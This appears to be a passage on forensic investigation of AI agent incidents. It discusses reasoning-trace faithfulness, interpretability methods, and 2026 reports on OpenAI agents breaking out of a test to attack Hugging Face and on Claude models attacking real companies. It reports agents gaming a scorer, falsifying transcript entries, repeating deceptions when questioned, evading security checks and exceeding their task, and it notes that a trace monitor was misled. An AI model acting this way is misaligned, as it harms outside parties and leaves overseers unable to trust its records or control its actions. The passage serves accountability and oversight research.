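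*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes between whether traces accurately report the causes of a model's behaviour and whether a monitor can use them to catch bad behaviour. A monitor might catch most bad behaviour using traces that misreport its causes, much as a doctor can diagnose an illness from a patient's mistaken account of it. An expert witness therefore can't cite a good detection rate as an error rate for explanations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions on which monitoring depends. If they did so for every version, an expert could cite figures for the model that failed instead of for an older one.

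A trace is often better evidence of what an agent had taken into account than of what caused its action. In simulated hacking exercises run by the AI Security Institute, Astra usually asked the user's permission for certain actions. It sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had identified the messages as automated in its trace. Such a trace makes it hard to argue that the agent mistook the message for approval, but it does not establish why the agent went ahead. Astra also often noted in its traces that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how far this affected Astra's actions.

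### Reasons that an agent gives later

If investigators ask the agent why it issued the refund, its answer will be a different kind of evidence from the trace. The model wrote the trace before it acted, so the trace could have influenced the action. The answer is new text, based on the model's training and whatever records it receives with the question. If those records do not include the original trace, the model has to guess the reason from the transcript, as an outsider would.

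Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not how it had calculated the sum.

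An agent questioned later can also repeat an earlier deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. According to OpenAI, when asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or did not correct what it had falsified.

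Asking the agent can still be useful, because its answer may suggest a factor nobody had considered, which the investigator should then test by replay. A report should state whether each quoted reason comes from the original trace or a later interview, since a reader could easily confuse them.

### Evidence from inside the model

If an agent's own words are unreliable, an investigator with the weights can examine its activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The original activations disappear from the chips almost at once, but if somebody logged the full text and kept the exact weights, an expert can recompute nearly the same numbers by running the text through the model again.

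The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from many texts with the property, such as instructions from an attacker, and many without it. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*w* · *h* + *b*

is high for activations *h* from the first group and low for the others. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft could run such a probe on the malicious email. A high score would suggest that Copilot's model had registered the instructions as an attack, which would make a simple failure to recognise them less likely.

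A high score would not prove that the model used this information. To test that, the researchers would have to alter the model's relevant activations and check whether its behavior changed. A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanies the property, such as the odd formatting of many malicious emails.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first make a more readable copy of parts of the model, in which each unit tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. They then trace which units influenced which others for one prompt, up to the final word. The addition example comes from such a graph. Rudin's objection applies here because the copy is a second model and may work differently from the original. Anthropic's researchers therefore checked their main findings by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

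"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (Anthropic, 2025) reports that attribution graphs, which trace the internal steps behind a model's output, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even a successful graph showed only part of the mechanism, and understanding one could take hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer. An investigator would first have to find the one or two decisions worth examining, probably by replaying the agent's run, and could then expect a useful graph for only some of them.

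Training-data attribution looks further back and estimates which training examples contributed most to an output. A common version asks how the model's error on the output *x* would change if one training example *z* had counted slightly more:

influence = −∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's error, ∇*L* is the direction of parameter change that would increase that error fastest, and *H* describes how the error curves around the trained parameters. A large negative value means the example made the output more likely. Nobody can compute *H* exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such results are sensitive to assumptions and hard for outsiders to reproduce.

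The provider in their example could get much stronger evidence by repeating the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples and comparing how often the two versions recommend the fraudulent product. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Developers already use activations to study their newest models. In its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described internal patterns linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on noticing the test. A year later, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating as Astra's traces became less informative. Both companies were testing their own models, with full access and in settings they had designed, and an accident investigator would seldom have either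 advantage.

None of these techniques was used in the Tesla, Trivago, Houston or UnitedHealth cases, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their wider workflow across real investigations. Courts have linked outputs to training data by simpler means. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's responses to simple prompts and concluded that the models had memorised them. That comparison works when a model repeats a text almost word for word, but it would not help the financial firm's clients, because biased advice need not resemble any particular training example.

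An American expert who relied on an attribution graph would also have to satisfy Rule 702, and a success rate of one in four on short prompts would make that harder. She would do better to use the graph to choose what to change in a replay, such as one sentence in the customer's message.

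## The 2026 investigations of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

Most studies of the records agents leave behind use failures that researchers staged. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Within seven weeks, three detailed accounts of the failure had appeared, each based on different records.

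Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), reproduces the timeline's summary. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a 91-page report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

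| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, and logs from an outside machine the agents had used | Its own systems, staff, models and training records | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews with nine of its researchers |
| Main evidence | About 17,600 agent actions | Security alerts, test runs and past training runs | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, and over 70,000 messages and files |
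| Questions | What did the intruder do, and what did it reach? | What happened, why did the safeguards fail, and what should change? | What did the agents do, what reasons did they state, and did they cooperate or conceal anything? |
| Agents' aim | To steal the test's solutions | To find the solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |

### Whose agents they were

Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to autonomous AI agents but says the company did not know which model ran them. Using its log of more than 17,000 events, the company could put the actions in order and separate real damage from decoys.

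The later timeline covers 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face matched the logs it had recovered from the outside machine with those of its own platform. About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total number of actions is a poor measure of harm. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names suggested a connection with the test.

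OpenAI found the connection independently. After a security alert on 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. It is also good evidence, because the two companies had separately recorded the same credentials and could identify the agents without interpreting anything a model had written.

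### How METR and Redwood rebuilt the sequence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

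The researchers at first had about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the researchers couldn't tell how much they were missing. To measure this, they used OpenAI's copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had written to one another. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

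OpenAI then supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule that was meant to find every agent that had used the main board that week. The researchers repeated their test on the combined collection:

| Result of tracing 100 random messages | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

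The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity because many transcripts had gaps. The coverage figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of 100. With 93 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often technical resets had erased part of a transcript, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with the sample.

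The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date. They estimated the times in between from the number of steps. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Most of the known times were close together, so the test is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy where they were sparse. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those actions were within a few minutes.

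Falsified entries, in which the record of an action did not match what the agent had done, were harder to deal with and appeared in over 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while Wijk and colleagues report altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the difference.

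The researchers established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also worked out the order of the main events, but could not find out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

### Stealing answers or studying the scoring

Hugging Face reasonably inferred from the datasets the agents had copied that the agents wanted to steal the solutions instead of solving the problems. However, an agent that wanted to know how the test was scored might have copied the same datasets, and it is hard to tell the two aims apart from a log of commands.

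Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they had already worked out which answers the test expected. Their reasoning traces indicate that they did not submit those answers because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject anything obtained by a forbidden route. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' false belief about the scoring is therefore part of the explanation, and Hugging Face could hardly have discovered it from its own logs.

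An AI analyst then examined the traces of 100 agents that had joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When asked for one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer worked.

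A reasoning trace can omit what influenced a model, so these figures would be weak evidence by themselves, but the messages support them. Before the attack, most activity on the board concerned ways to deceive or interfere with the scoring. The evidence suggests that both aims mattered and that scoring was more often the main one. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before they published, and checking it was not part of their task.

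The traces are better evidence of what the agents recognised. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One accepted this but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

### What OpenAI reported about training and its own response

The agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the question of how the agents had learned to behave this way, so the only account comes from OpenAI. The company searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the main model. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and training rewarded the result. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became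 more common. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that agents had generalised from training with an approved tool for working together.

These trends fit the theory that the models learned the behaviour in training, but they don't prove it. A more capable model might cheat more often because it finds more opportunities. OpenAI could test the theory by training a comparable model without the flawed tasks, but it reports no such experiment.

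The evidence about impossible tasks is more specific. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of this difference may have arisen because agents with easier tasks finished before they found the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

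OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. This suggests that the sparse instructions in the July test contributed to the failure. But the experiments changed the instructions and software together and did not replay the original runs.

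The report gives a fairly full list of missed warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue.

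OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the organisational explanation is incomplete. Some of the analysis may also remain private. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI describes the firm as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, so legal privilege may cover CrowdStrike's work.

### AI systems as investigators

No person could have read all this material in the time available. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Hugging Face, METR and Anthropic used AI systems to examine the evidence, and all three had difficulties.

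Hugging Face first tried to investigate the breach with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in-house. The analysis took hours instead of days. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

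The researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and the AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. One analyst missed a large amount of data in an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one described an agent's disguised attack without making clear that the attack was deceptive. The first search for deception missed all the falsified entries. The researchers believe that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

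GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because other copies of it had taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model, although it did so before it knew whose agents were involved.

An expert witness could defend the timestamps and coverage better than the labels that describe the agents' motives. The researchers tested the timestamps and coverage against known answers, so they can state an error rate for each, but they have none for the labels. An American judge applying Rule 702 might reasonably accept the sequence of events and be much more doubtful about the 60% figure. A second team could label a sample of the same transcripts by hand, which would at least show how often the AI analyst was wrong.

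### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and agreed on seven questions with them, including one it had asked them to add. It could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the reasoning traces, although the researchers' private version had more than 100. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The agreement excluded the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own inquiry and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure.

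These terms are much weaker than the NTSB's in a crash investigation. In an online discussion of the report, one critic praised the researchers but blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted legislation to force companies to grant access after serious incidents if they would not do so voluntarily.

Wijk and colleagues answer some of this in the report. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice after their drafts described gaps in the data. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

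The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. This shows a weakness of voluntary access, since investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be gentle. The factual findings still seem fairly safe, because the investigators devised their own test of coverage, reported that their first data were badly incomplete, and disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. The report's narrow scope is a more serious problem, because a reader could easily mistake the lack of comment on OpenAI's management for approval.

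Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much such terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know they can't check the conclusions for themselves.

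### METR's standard for finding root causes

METR had made a more ambitious proposal in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every incident in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. In May, METR had already documented 44 such incidents among the major developers.

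Some of METR's questions for investigators are about the incident: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about the cause: whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned changes would remove the cause.

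| What METR wants investigators to have | What METR and Redwood had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreement |
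| Ideally, experiments that retrain a model without parts of its data | Outside the agreement |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, the six days at OpenAI were a good first stage. Whether anyone outside OpenAI will carry out the second stage is therefore more important than the objection that the visits were too short. OpenAI has kept the main model in restricted storage, so a later investigator could still run it.

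### The inquiry at Anthropic

A fuller investigation may come from Anthropic, which announced in September 2026 that METR would examine four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

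Anthropic has already found evidence while preparing for the inquiry. In July, it disclosed three incidents after an AI-assisted search for transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that this search had missed, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

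Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude repeatedly said so in its reasoning traces. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

Replays and a closer reading of the traces counted against the initial explanation that Claude Mythos 5 attacked mainly because it believed it was in a simulation. Researchers reran the model from several points in its transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief in a simulation had been the main cause, weakening the grounds for it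 should have made the attacks less frequent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its mistaken assumption about permission therefore appears to have been part of the cause.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only internally, had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the good outcome may have been luck, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript.

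Claude's mistaken reasoning could also have misled an automated investigator. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads reasoning traces and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's account led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training. It found examples of the same biased reasoning in training runs, but unlike the cheating at OpenAI, they did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more training on safe behaviour reduced the bias in a separate test, which is better evidence for a possible remedy than for the original cause. With its access to confidential information, METR could become the first outside body to check such claims.

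### What regulators could do with the reports

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, before it knew the agents were OpenAI's. In August, Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Act's main offences require intent, and there is much more published evidence of the agents' reasoning than of what anyone at OpenAI intended. The missed warnings would help Hugging Face more in a negligence claim, because they suggest that OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier.

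Since nobody was hurt, OpenAI's duty to report the incident under California's SB 53 may depend on whether a model deceived the company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, including OpenAI's, but very rarely about deceiving people. A lawyer could use that evidence to argue either that a model deceived OpenAI or that none did.

In November, the European Commission questioned OpenAI but did not ask about the causes of the incident. Unlike METR, the AI Office has the power to demand explanations. It could use that power to pursue the questions about training that OpenAI's agreement left out, and METR's list would be a sensible place to start. Kim van Sparrentak wants liability rules for AI testing, which could also help the victim of an incident like this one.
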